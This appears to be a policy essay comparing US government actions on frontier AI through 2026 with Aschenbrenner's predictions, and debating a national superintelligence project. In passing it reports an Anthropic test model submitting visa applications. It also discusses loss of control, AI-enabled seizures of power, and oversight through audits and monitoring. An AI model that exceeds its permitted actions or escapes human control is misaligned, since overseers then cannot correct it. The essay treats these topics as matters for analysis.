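Officials reacted much more strongly in spring 2026, when they could see a new model's abilities. Anthropic's Mythos was so good at finding flaws in software that the company didn't release it to the public. *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* report, describes a White House briefing on the latest models that helped alarm Vance. In April he held a call with the heads of the largest AI companies, including Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk.

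Vance told them that such models could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and that local governments weren't equipped to cope. "We all need to work together on this," he said. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, were also on the call. Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026), citing CNBC, describes what may be the same conversation, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos.

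Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, summoned the heads of big banks to an urgent meeting at the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Amodei. At the time, the government was fighting Anthropic in court because the Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" (Axios, *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw*, 2026).

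This time, within weeks, officials had asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, put Cairncross in charge of the response, and considered a formal review process for the most advanced models. Ramkumar and colleagues present this as a shift from earlier language about beating China and removing barriers. The change may have been less sudden than it looked, because one source in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said work on the review framework had begun before Mythos. Sacks thought people were wrong to treat the model as an existential threat, provided everyone used such tools to strengthen their defences.

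This is the warning most likely to have influenced officials, but it was about hacking. Vance's fears about hospitals and water plants didn't depend on AI improving itself or a rival gaining a decisive lead. The White House also still regarded beating China as an existential priority, although the two governments were considering official talks about the risks of AI before Trump met Xi Jinping in May.

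By September, senior officials had been meeting almost daily for months to discuss possible safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Vance told a Christian podcaster that a "burial ceremony" for a retired AI model made him very uncomfortable, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*.

### Congress and automated AI research

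In the second half of 2026, some members of Congress began to take up the danger of self-improving AI. Much of the immediate pressure came from people who had worked on the technology. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and warned that the whole industry was rushing to build self-improving systems that could destroy humanity. Evan Hubinger, a senior scientist at the company, responded that AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity within a decade, and that Anthropic had no plan for the problem.

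Both warnings appear in *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*, from the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat. Gallego asked for a committee with subpoena power, starting with the next Congress in January 2027. He argued that "Congress does not need to resolve every disagreement among experts about timelines" before responding. That is sensible, since a committee takes time to set up and would do little harm if the danger turns out to be distant. But Gallego also wanted the committee to cover jobs, children, elections, energy and American leadership in AI, which could leave little time for self-improving systems. His fellow Democrat Ben Ray Luján also called for a select committee (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*).

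A House Oversight subcommittee roundtable on AI and American power suggests how easily lawmakers' attention can scatter. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, one member asked about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. Another worried that a model with moral objections might prevent American forces from taking lethal action, and a third raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran.

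In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls for a committee of both chambers to address the danger of automated AI research, which it considers serious and urgent. The Institute for Progress' *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends 23 measures. Under these, Congress would require companies to be open about how they manage the risks of automated research, and it would protect whistleblowers. Congress would also give the government's AI testing centre at least $84 million a year and let the centre advise senior officials directly. This funding and direct access would partly provide the independent judgement that RAND's participants wanted.

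Other proposals went much further. Senator Bernie Sanders called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). On 7 December Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, called for an immediate pause on developing advanced models and building data centres, and a halt to chip sales to China (Popli, *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Her proposal partly answers the question that had stopped Vance, because withholding chips would slow China while the United States paused. It wouldn't stop Chinese developers from using the chips they already had or from making their own.

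Slotkin (2026) also wants a joint committee that can pass laws and oversee the industry, citing Congress's approach to nuclear energy in the 1940s as the precedent. Aschenbrenner had taken a model of how the government could build a superintelligence from the same decade.

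## What has the US government done, and does it match the predictions?

By December 2026 the US government had not publicly started a project to build superintelligence. It had put commercial AI onto classified networks, invited companies to let it test their most capable models before release, and reportedly got three of them to pause research that could help break encryption. Aschenbrenner had predicted that officials would step in once they grasped how powerful AI was becoming. They did step in, but mainly out of concern about hacking and code-breaking, and they left competing companies to build the models.

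### From Biden's memorandum to the Genesis Mission

President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) in October 2024, four months after Aschenbrenner published his essays. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* gives the full title, which lists three aims: American leadership in AI, the use of AI for national security, and AI that is safe, secure and trustworthy. Biden assigned testing of the most advanced models to a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and companies took part voluntarily. Testers were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with biological or chemical weapons, and whether it could automate the development of other models with such abilities.

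That last instruction comes close to the idea of an intelligence explosion. But Biden treated automated AI development as one of several dangers to test for, and he didn't order anyone to achieve it first.

On 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump told officials to end Biden's measures for regulating advanced models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. In July his administration released its AI Action Plan, which says the country is in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Aschenbrenner also wanted to win a race, but he thought private companies couldn't do it alone. The plan says companies will win if the government gets out of their way. It also says the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits from doing so. These arguments don't depend on AI improving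 quickly.

The Genesis Mission looks more like the project Aschenbrenner predicted. When Trump launched it in November 2025, he compared its urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. But its purpose is to use AI for science. The Department of Energy is combining its laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data so that AI can help researchers in fields such as fusion and materials. In June 2026 Trump told the department to also apply AI to national security through the mission. He did not tell it to build AGI, and the leading companies still develop their own models.

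### The order on frontier models

Anthropic's Mythos alarmed the White House in spring 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and intercepts communications, in charge of deciding which AI models are "covered frontier models". The decision depends on classified tests of how well a model can hack.

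Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners, and officials can help choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorises officials to require a licence before a company develops or releases a model.

The order is poorly suited to an intelligence explosion. It wouldn't cover a model that could do most AI research but was mediocre at hacking, although a model that good at programming would probably be good at hacking too. A more serious problem is that the 30 days lead up to a release, while an intelligence explosion would begin with models that a company uses internally, perhaps for months before anyone outside sees them. Developers can ask officials to assess a model during development, but they don't have to.

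Much of the rest concerns ordinary cyberdefence. Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse within 30 days, where the AI industry and infrastructure operators would coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute patches. He also wanted defensive tools to reach rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, nearly the same places Vance had worried about in his April call with the companies.

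### What NSPM-11 means by a "decisive" advantage

Three days later Trump replaced NSM-25 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), in which he promises "a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The promise comes at the end of a passage about giving soldiers and intelligence officers the best AI tools, buying those tools quickly, and making sure nobody can cut off the supply during a war. In that context it means something more modest than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, despite the similar wording. In the memorandum Trump never mentions AGI, superintelligence or AI that improves itself.

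He bases the policy on four pillars. "Adoption" means giving national security staff the most advanced models without delay, and "adaptation" means fitting commercial or open-source AI to their work. "Assurance" means checking that the systems are reliable and controllable, and that no supplier can switch them off or alter them without the government's approval. "Accountability" means keeping commanders and agency heads responsible for respecting the law and civil liberties.

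In June 2026, Trump gave officials 120 days to update how they buy AI. He wanted national security staff to catch up with the public in the models they could use. Aschenbrenner had instead imagined a government in command of a superintelligence that no rival could match.

Trump also asked for a plan for high-security computing facilities and a range for testing AI. Both could one day be useful to a national project, but *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the White House's summary of the memorandum, describes the facilities as places to run future AI systems.

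Trump called for a classified annex to the policy within 90 days, so readers of the public text can't rule out that officials are planning for superintelligence in private. But his public instructions point away from a single project. He complains that earlier administrations fostered "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", and he wants agencies to buy from many companies, large and small. Merging the leading companies would create the kind of dependence he criticizes. In May the Pentagon had announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on classified networks.

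The concern about suppliers comes largely from the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. As Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, the Pentagon demanded the right to use the company's model for all lawful purposes. Anthropic refused to drop two limits from its contract, which barred the model's use in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. In NSPM-11, Trump told agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, though agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year.

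Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the government depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". Because it can't build the best models itself, it uses contracts to influence the companies that do. For now, the government is a powerful customer, but its anxiety about this dependence could later motivate it to take over, as Aschenbrenner predicted.

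Commentators disagree about how much NSPM-11 changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting caution first to putting speed first. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official whose work on how armies adopt technology Mitre had cited to the Senate, finds more continuity than change, partly because both presidents insisted on human responsibility. But he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out its own rules. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to civil liberties.

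Biden's instruction to test whether models could automate the development of other dangerous models, which dealt directly with the intelligence explosion, ended when NSM-25 did. Neither of Trump's public June directives contains anything like it.

Congress has been more willing to use the term AGI. In the defence authorisation act for 2026, it told the Pentagon to set up a committee on the future of AI, including AGI. An amendment proposed in June 2026 goes further, calling for war games about how AGI could cause a national security crisis or create "strategic opportunities", and for plans to respond (House Rules Committee, 2026). It also lists the ability to produce "increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" alongside hacking and strategic deception. That is much closer to Aschenbrenner's concerns than anything in NSPM-11, but it was only a proposal.

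### Selling chips to China

A government that expected an intelligence explosion would care a great deal about who had advanced AI chips. The Biden administration tightened its export controls shortly before leaving office. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the fast memory that AI chips need, and in January 2025 it published a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and for the weights of the most powerful models that companies had not published. In May 2025, days before most of the licensing rules were due to apply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the system.

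Its policy on chip sales to China then changed direction more than once. In April 2025 officials required Nvidia to get a licence to sell the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the earlier limits. By August they had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default. In December 2026 Slotkin called for a halt to chip sales, which suggests that the government was still allowing some.

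Supporters of these sales argue that it is better for Chinese companies to depend on American chips than to develop their own. That is reasonable in a long commercial contest, but much less so if a lead of a few months could decide who dominates the century, because the United States would be selling its rival the means to close the gap. The H200 decision is therefore stronger evidence than any omission from NSPM-11 that the administration had not accepted Aschenbrenner's argument, at least at the time.

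### The "Super Intelligence Force"

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". He has been trying to rebrand AI in general as "super intelligence", as the Associated Press explains in Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), so the name is weak evidence that he has come round to the idea of superintelligence. When the task force's leaders address "all SI companies", they mean AI companies.

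Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. Vance, Sacks and the defence and Treasury secretaries are also members, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The group reports to Trump and Wiles, his chief of staff.

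The task force's main job so far is to write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and how the federal government should respond. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started the 120-day clock. That makes the report due around 12 February 2027. The leaders also commissioned a study from the president's science advisers, which will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity and other technologies with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The last could include the danger of losing control of AI, depending on how the advisers read it.

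The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems. The leaders said they would not tolerate late warnings. The first case they took up involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

In late September, the companies' chief executives signed a self-regulation accord at the White House that provides for internal risk reviews, outside audits and oversight by company boards, according to IANS's *Tech giants unite on safeguards for super intelligence* (2026). Trump has called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal force, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it some.

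On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The task force and the companies set January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026).

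*白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that nobody has yet fully defined the "critical areas" that the companies' internal controls must monitor. The definition matters more than the dates because, if it leaves out automated AI research, an auditor could approve a company's controls without asking how much its current model was doing to build the next one.

### Guarding the labs

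Aschenbrenner's warnings about espionage have had more official support than his warnings about superintelligence. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). Aschenbrenner had predicted the loss of the key secrets behind AGI, and the latest date he gave for it had just passed. The testimony is consistent with his warnings, but it doesn't show that China had obtained those secrets, and the victims of a successful theft might not know about it.

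In NSPM-11, Trump gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the NSA and other intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with "willing" companies. Officials can share intelligence about threats, help to vet staff, test a company's systems by attacking them, and improve the physical security of data centres. They can also do security research that companies couldn't do alone and give the kind of technical support that weapons makers receive. One stated aim is to stop hostile "distillation", in which someone copies a model by training another model on its answers.

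This list overlaps heavily with what Aschenbrenner wanted, except that companies can decline. A spy needs to get into only one leading company, so the value of a voluntary scheme depends on the least careful of them. Tight security also slows research, so a company that adopts it may lose ground to an American competitor that doesn't.

*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA was working with AI companies against foreign spying by 8 December, so some cooperation has followed the order. But two days earlier, *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) noted that the labs still secure and police themselves.

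### The NSA steps into research

The clearest case so far of a security agency intervening in what AI companies study came the same week. Since the summer, at least three companies had been telling the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei reports that they had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to break encryption.

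*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Geo News, cites sources who said that Anthropic had been holding back such research since October, that Google's had nearly stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei was less sure that every company had complied, and the NSA would not say whether it had made the request. However, *Tech companies back U.S. call to upgrade encryption systems* (PBS News, 2026) reports that the NSA had announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some systems now in use.

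The NSA was also considering longer-lasting rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances to do sensitive work on cryptography, and the agency might get the first look at any important finding. The companies would also have to limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in encryption. Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Governments often demand clearances for secret work they pay for, but they have rarely used them to restrict theoretical science.

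OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government was right to make such decisions about encryption, which he called "a little bit of special case". Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, thought the effort would fail because foreign AI companies would do the research themselves.

Secrecy can delay a rival, as in Aschenbrenner's example of Szilard and Fermi, but only while the rival can't easily make the discovery itself. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that Chinese models were, by some estimates, only 90 days behind American ones. If Chinese researchers kept working on the same problems during the pause, they could have closed most of a 90-day gap in this field. The pause also holds up Americans who want to find out which systems need replacing. A short pause is easier to defend, since it gives people time to move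 to newer encryption that the discoveries don't affect.

VandeHei reports that the government's involvement goes beyond cryptography. The NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, "like a secret regulatory regime". He doesn't explain what legal power officials used. Trump wrote in June that his order on frontier models gave nobody the authority to require a licence. But a company that wants government contracts and good relations with the White House may treat a request as an instruction. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role almost certainly helped Clayton, who oversees the agency, get the job of leading the task force.

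Aschenbrenner was right that intelligence officials would start to intervene privately in the work of AI companies, and they did so a little earlier than he expected. But the NSA was breaking codes long before language models existed, so its officials could see the danger without believing in an intelligence explosion. They also used their influence to slow American research. Aschenbrenner would accept some delay in return for security, but his project was meant to reach superintelligence first.

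### The predictions beside the record

The money has also come from a different source than Aschenbrenner expected. Private companies, not Congress, are paying for most of the construction, and the White House lists their investment commitments among Trump's achievements. Even the secure computing facilities and test range in NSPM-11 depend on Congress funding them. But Aschenbrenner predicted that the government would start its project by 2027 or 2028, so the lack of one at the end of 2026 doesn't yet prove him wrong.

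| Aschenbrenner's prediction | Record to early December 2026 | Match so far |
|---|---|---|
| The mood in Washington turns sombre around 2026 or 2027 | Mythos and the encryption findings alarmed senior officials, who met almost daily for months | Good, though hacking and code-breaking were the main causes |
| The government locks down the labs | The NSA helps willing companies with security, and reportedly had three pause cryptography research | Partial |
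| Companies work with the Pentagon as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does | Eight companies agreed to put their AI on classified networks | Partial, since they still decide what models to build |
| The leading companies merge into a joint venture | Trump ordered agencies to buy from many competing suppliers | None |
| Congress provides trillions for chips and power | Private companies pay for most of it | None |
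| A few hundred researchers move to a secure site | No public sign of one | None |
| A government AGI project is under way by 2028 at the latest | The Genesis Mission applies AI to science and security, and companies build the leading models | None yet |

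## Should the United States build superintelligence through a national project?

By the end of 2026 the US government was supervising AI companies but not running its own AGI project. Many people who want the government to go further argue that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest. If they are right, China has a strong reason to stop an American project, a mistake by the builders could be fatal, and whoever runs the project could dominate Americans too. The case for protecting AI companies from spies is much stronger than the case for a national project, and protecting them doesn't require merging them.

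### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the USCC's annual report. Congress would authorise and fund multiyear contracts between the executive branch and leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the government's system for defence orders, so that suppliers had to fill the project's orders first.

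The commissioners defined AGI as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second standard is much closer to superintelligence. In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the two standards leave it unclear what the project would have to build. Lovely also found that the 793-page report mentions AGI only a few times, always in recommendations to race for it. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI, but the report contains no evidence for this.

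The evidence the commissioners gave mostly shows the United States ahead. They cited an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced logic chips, and industry estimates that Chinese AI models trailed by at least one or two years. They also thought censorship might hold Chinese developers back, since each company had to prepare at least 20,000 questions to test whether its model gave "safe" answers. These are good reasons to protect a lead, but they don't explain why the companies that had won it needed a crash programme to keep it.

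Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the country should always assume China might be further along than it looks, and shouldn't wait for intelligence agencies to discover this. Preparing for surprises is sensible, but this argument would justify a crash programme whatever the evidence. In the late 1950s American hawks warned of a "missile gap", but the Soviet Union turned out to have four intercontinental missiles when the United States had dozens. Asked about losing control of AGI, Kuiken said he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese one, which assumes that one of the two governments would be in control.

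Kuiken expected the project to work through contracts with companies, as the Manhattan Project had. In the Manhattan Project, though, the army directed the contractors' work and kept it secret. If AI companies went on deciding what to build and whom to sell it to, the result would be a very large procurement programme. *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, from the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank, uses the comparison even more loosely. It proposes "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project while also promising cost-effective moves and conservative spending.

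Aschenbrenner meant the comparison more seriously. He argued in *The Project* that superintelligence would be a decisive weapon, that China would make a formidable effort to get it, and that only a government could keep Chinese spies out.

### Amodei's entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed an alliance of democracies that he called an "entente". The allies would secure their supply chains, build AI quickly, and keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported them. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would eventually do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position at the end of the Cold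 War.

He did not think this required a government to own or merge the companies. In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled American ones, he argued that export controls on chips could determine whether only the United States and its allies had the most powerful AI. He thought AI's ability to help build better AI might then turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

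By January 2026 Amodei was paying much more attention to what could go wrong on his own side. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that it was "deeply unclear" whether our social and political systems were mature enough for such power. He still thought stopping was unrealistic, but he wanted democracies to deny China chips and use some of the time this gained to build AI more carefully. He also wanted them not to use AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements.

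The physicist Max Tegmark argued that, ethics aside, the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests because the allies would be racing to build something they couldn't control. A reviewer at Current Affairs objected that Amodei divides the world too neatly into good democracies and bad autocracies while helping to arm an American president who had just invaded another country. Amodei's proposed limits on domestic surveillance partly answer this objection, but only if governments accept them, and the Pentagon has fought his company over a similar limit.

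### What a secure project would need

Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, spent a year studying how a government project could work and interviewed more than 100 specialists for *America's Superintelligence Project*. They think the right kind of project could give the United States a decisive and possibly permanent advantage, but they also describe many ways to get it wrong.

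The project would need a new data centre using about a gigawatt of power, roughly as much as 750,000 American homes. Its builders would have to plan for security from the start, but important components come from China, and most of the best chips come from Taiwan. Moving these supply chains would take years, and a project that used existing parts might install Chinese surveillance or sabotage devices in its own data centre. Staffing would also be hard, because a large fraction of leading researchers at American labs are Chinese nationals, whom the Harrises consider vulnerable to pressure from Beijing. Excluding them all would deprive the project of much of its talent and wouldn't stop spies of other nationalities.

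They treat control as a military problem as well as a safety problem. They want AI that can disable an adversary's capabilities, but such a weapon is useless if it misreads its instructions or causes serious unintended damage. They accept that a superintelligence may be impossible to control, and say this possibility should weigh heavily in the decision.

The greatest difficulty may be timing. Few people will pay for security that assumes superintelligence is coming until it looks close, and by then there won't be time to redesign chips and build a new site. Former intelligence officials and others described to the Harrises one scenario in which China watches an American company approach superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the company's remaining work, and has Chinese companies finish the job. Faster American research would then mainly help China. This is a good argument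 for spending heavily on security early, with or without a national project.

The Harrises also want the project to disrupt similar projects abroad from the beginning. China could hardly mistake that for civilian research.

### The trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant advocates of a race to superintelligence that the first country to build it would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who accepts both assumptions should fear the race itself, because it could lead to a great-power war, an AI that nobody controls, or the end of American democracy.

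Supporters of a project can avoid this argument by dropping the assumption that superintelligence would defeat a nuclear power. Kuiken, for example, spoke of the benefits of moving first without making that claim. But without it, the United States would lose less than its independence by coming second, which makes a crash programme harder to justify. The argument is also weaker against people who want superintelligence for profit, medicine or conquest, since Katzke and Futerman are answering those who want it for protection.

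### Would China attack?

Katzke and Futerman see three ways the United States could race to superintelligence without a serious risk of war, but each has a problem. China might not understand what was at stake, in which case there would be no Chinese effort to beat. The United States might keep its progress secret, but satellites can detect enormous data centres and the power stations that supply them. Or China might think it could still win, but that would require a race so close that neither side had time to be careful.

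The project would gain little if Chinese spies could copy its work, because China would keep pace, but if they couldn't, China may feel that it has to attack while it still can. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might try a limited strike with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, hoping that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over data centres. They cite a war game about an AI race in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

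There are good reasons to doubt that a government would attack the American programme to stop it from building superintelligence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) note in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. A strike might also fail to end the programme, and it would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. The United States had a nuclear monopoly until 1949, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building an atomic bomb.

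Katzke and Futerman's argument also has a timing problem. They say that only a very rapid leap in AI ability would be decisive, but China may not recognise a leap that rapid in time to attack. War is most likely if Chinese leaders become convinced in advance that a decisive leap is coming.

Rendall and colleagues think that clear evidence of an intelligence explosion could have this effect, and they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An open American race for dominance would give Chinese leaders one more reason to believe the worst. On current evidence, a deliberate Chinese attack seems unlikely, but a national project would make it more likely, especially if the project was doing well. (Sabotage short of war is easier to imagine.)

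A war could also start even if no one planned to stop a project. Governments can't count AI ability the way they count missiles, so each side might think it was stronger, and one might not know that the other had already hacked its systems.

### Could a lead pay for safety?

Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, as those racing to build it assume, people are more likely to lose control of it and the damage would be greater. They don't estimate how likely this is. The damage would be greater because a system that can defeat China's armed forces can probably defeat America's too. Control would also be harder to keep, since a lead becomes decisive only if AI improves extremely fast around the time it reaches superintelligence, and methods that controlled one model might then fail on a much stronger successor a few weeks later.

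Aschenbrenner answers, as Amodei did in 2026, that the leader can use some of its lead to slow down. But speeding up AI research doesn't lengthen this pause. If the United States is seven months ahead, it can stop for at most seven months before China catches up, even if the lead represents seventy months of progress at the ordinary pace. If China has a month-old copy of the weights, the pause can last only a month.

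If AI doubled the speed of safety research, researchers could still do fourteen months of work during the seven-month pause. That might be enough to fix a known fault. It would be much less useful if nobody knew how to tell whether the model was trustworthy, because the researchers would be relying on its help.

A larger lead would give the United States more time for safety work, but it would also give China more reason to attack, because China would be less likely to think it could win the race. This tradeoff is the most convincing part of the trap argument. Better security against theft would extend the time for safety work without making American AI any stronger, so it is probably a less provocative way to gain time than speeding up research.

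Even then, the government would have to be willing to stop. Rendall and colleagues complain that the Trump administration has pursued dominance while showing little interest in whether a superintelligence would do what people want. This criticism is slightly unfair now that the White House and companies have agreed on deadlines for outside audits, but an audit is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up seven months.

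### Power at home

Anyone who controls a weapon that can defeat every foreign army also has a decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman argue that a successful project would therefore threaten the democracy it was supposed to defend. A company, the head of the project or a group of security officials could use the AI to seize power. The public would also have had little say in what the AI was built to obey, because the race would have been fast and secret.

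Coups normally depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse to take part. AI could do enough of their work for a coup to succeed without them. Katzke and Futerman suggest building AI that puts constitutional principles above its operators' orders, much as a good soldier refuses an illegal order. Someone would have to decide what those principles required in a particular case, and the builders would have to build the system correctly under pressure.

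The Harrises want safeguards modelled on the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group can use the AI unchecked. This is a poor model for restraining a president. The American nuclear system has many ways to verify that an order is genuine, but the president alone decides whether to give one.

This objection applies even if superintelligence never overcomes nuclear deterrence. A government that couldn't find enemy submarines could still use AI to watch its citizens, flood them with propaganda or replace disloyal officials, and it could do so well before AI gave anyone a decisive advantage over China. Aschenbrenner is right that a private monopoly would be dangerous too, since nobody elects a chief executive. But that is a reason to avoid any monopoly, including a government one.

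### Giving safety research away

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* came out in October 2026, almost two years after *The Manhattan Trap*. Its three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control to AI. The main difference is that Rendall and colleagues don't assume well-informed leaders. They expect disbelief in superintelligence to make a preventive war less likely, but also to make governments careless about control. This combination doesn't arise in *The Manhattan Trap* because Katzke and Futerman assume that states are rational.

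Rendall and colleagues also have less faith in limiting what AI can do. They expect that better software will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be very hard to police. They put more hope in safety research, including research that one country does alone and then gives away. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns. They note that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union during the Cold War about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

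The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because a technique that makes AI follow instructions reliably also makes it a better worker and a better weapon, while a lock doesn't make a bomb more powerful. The government could still share tests for deception, accident reports and some monitoring methods. These would help China avoid a disaster without revealing much about how to train a stronger model.

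### If China won't stop

Supporters of a race can accept most of these dangers and reply that China will keep going anyway. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control, and that holding back leaves a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about survival would build it. It would change its mind only if a treaty cut the 20 per cent by more than half, or if it came to believe that the race was more than twice as dangerous as it had thought.

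Katzke and Futerman model the wider choice as a "trust dilemma", in which each country prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country and a race is worth 1. A country that races alone gets 2, and a country that holds back alone gets 0. (They print the last two payoffs the other way round from usual, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the other country did.) If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Restraint is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so even imperfect inspections might provide enough trust.

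That conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to being the sole winner. If that value were 9, each side would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, both would race however much they trusted each other. Much of the disagreement between Americans who want a race and those who want a treaty is therefore about how bad an American victory would be for Americans.

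Katzke and Futerman are also too optimistic about inspections. They expect a superintelligence project to look different from civilian AI, but companies train their best models for ordinary customers and could run automated researchers on the same chips they use to serve those customers. They do concede that inspections would become harder if developers could spread training across many sites or needed fewer chips.

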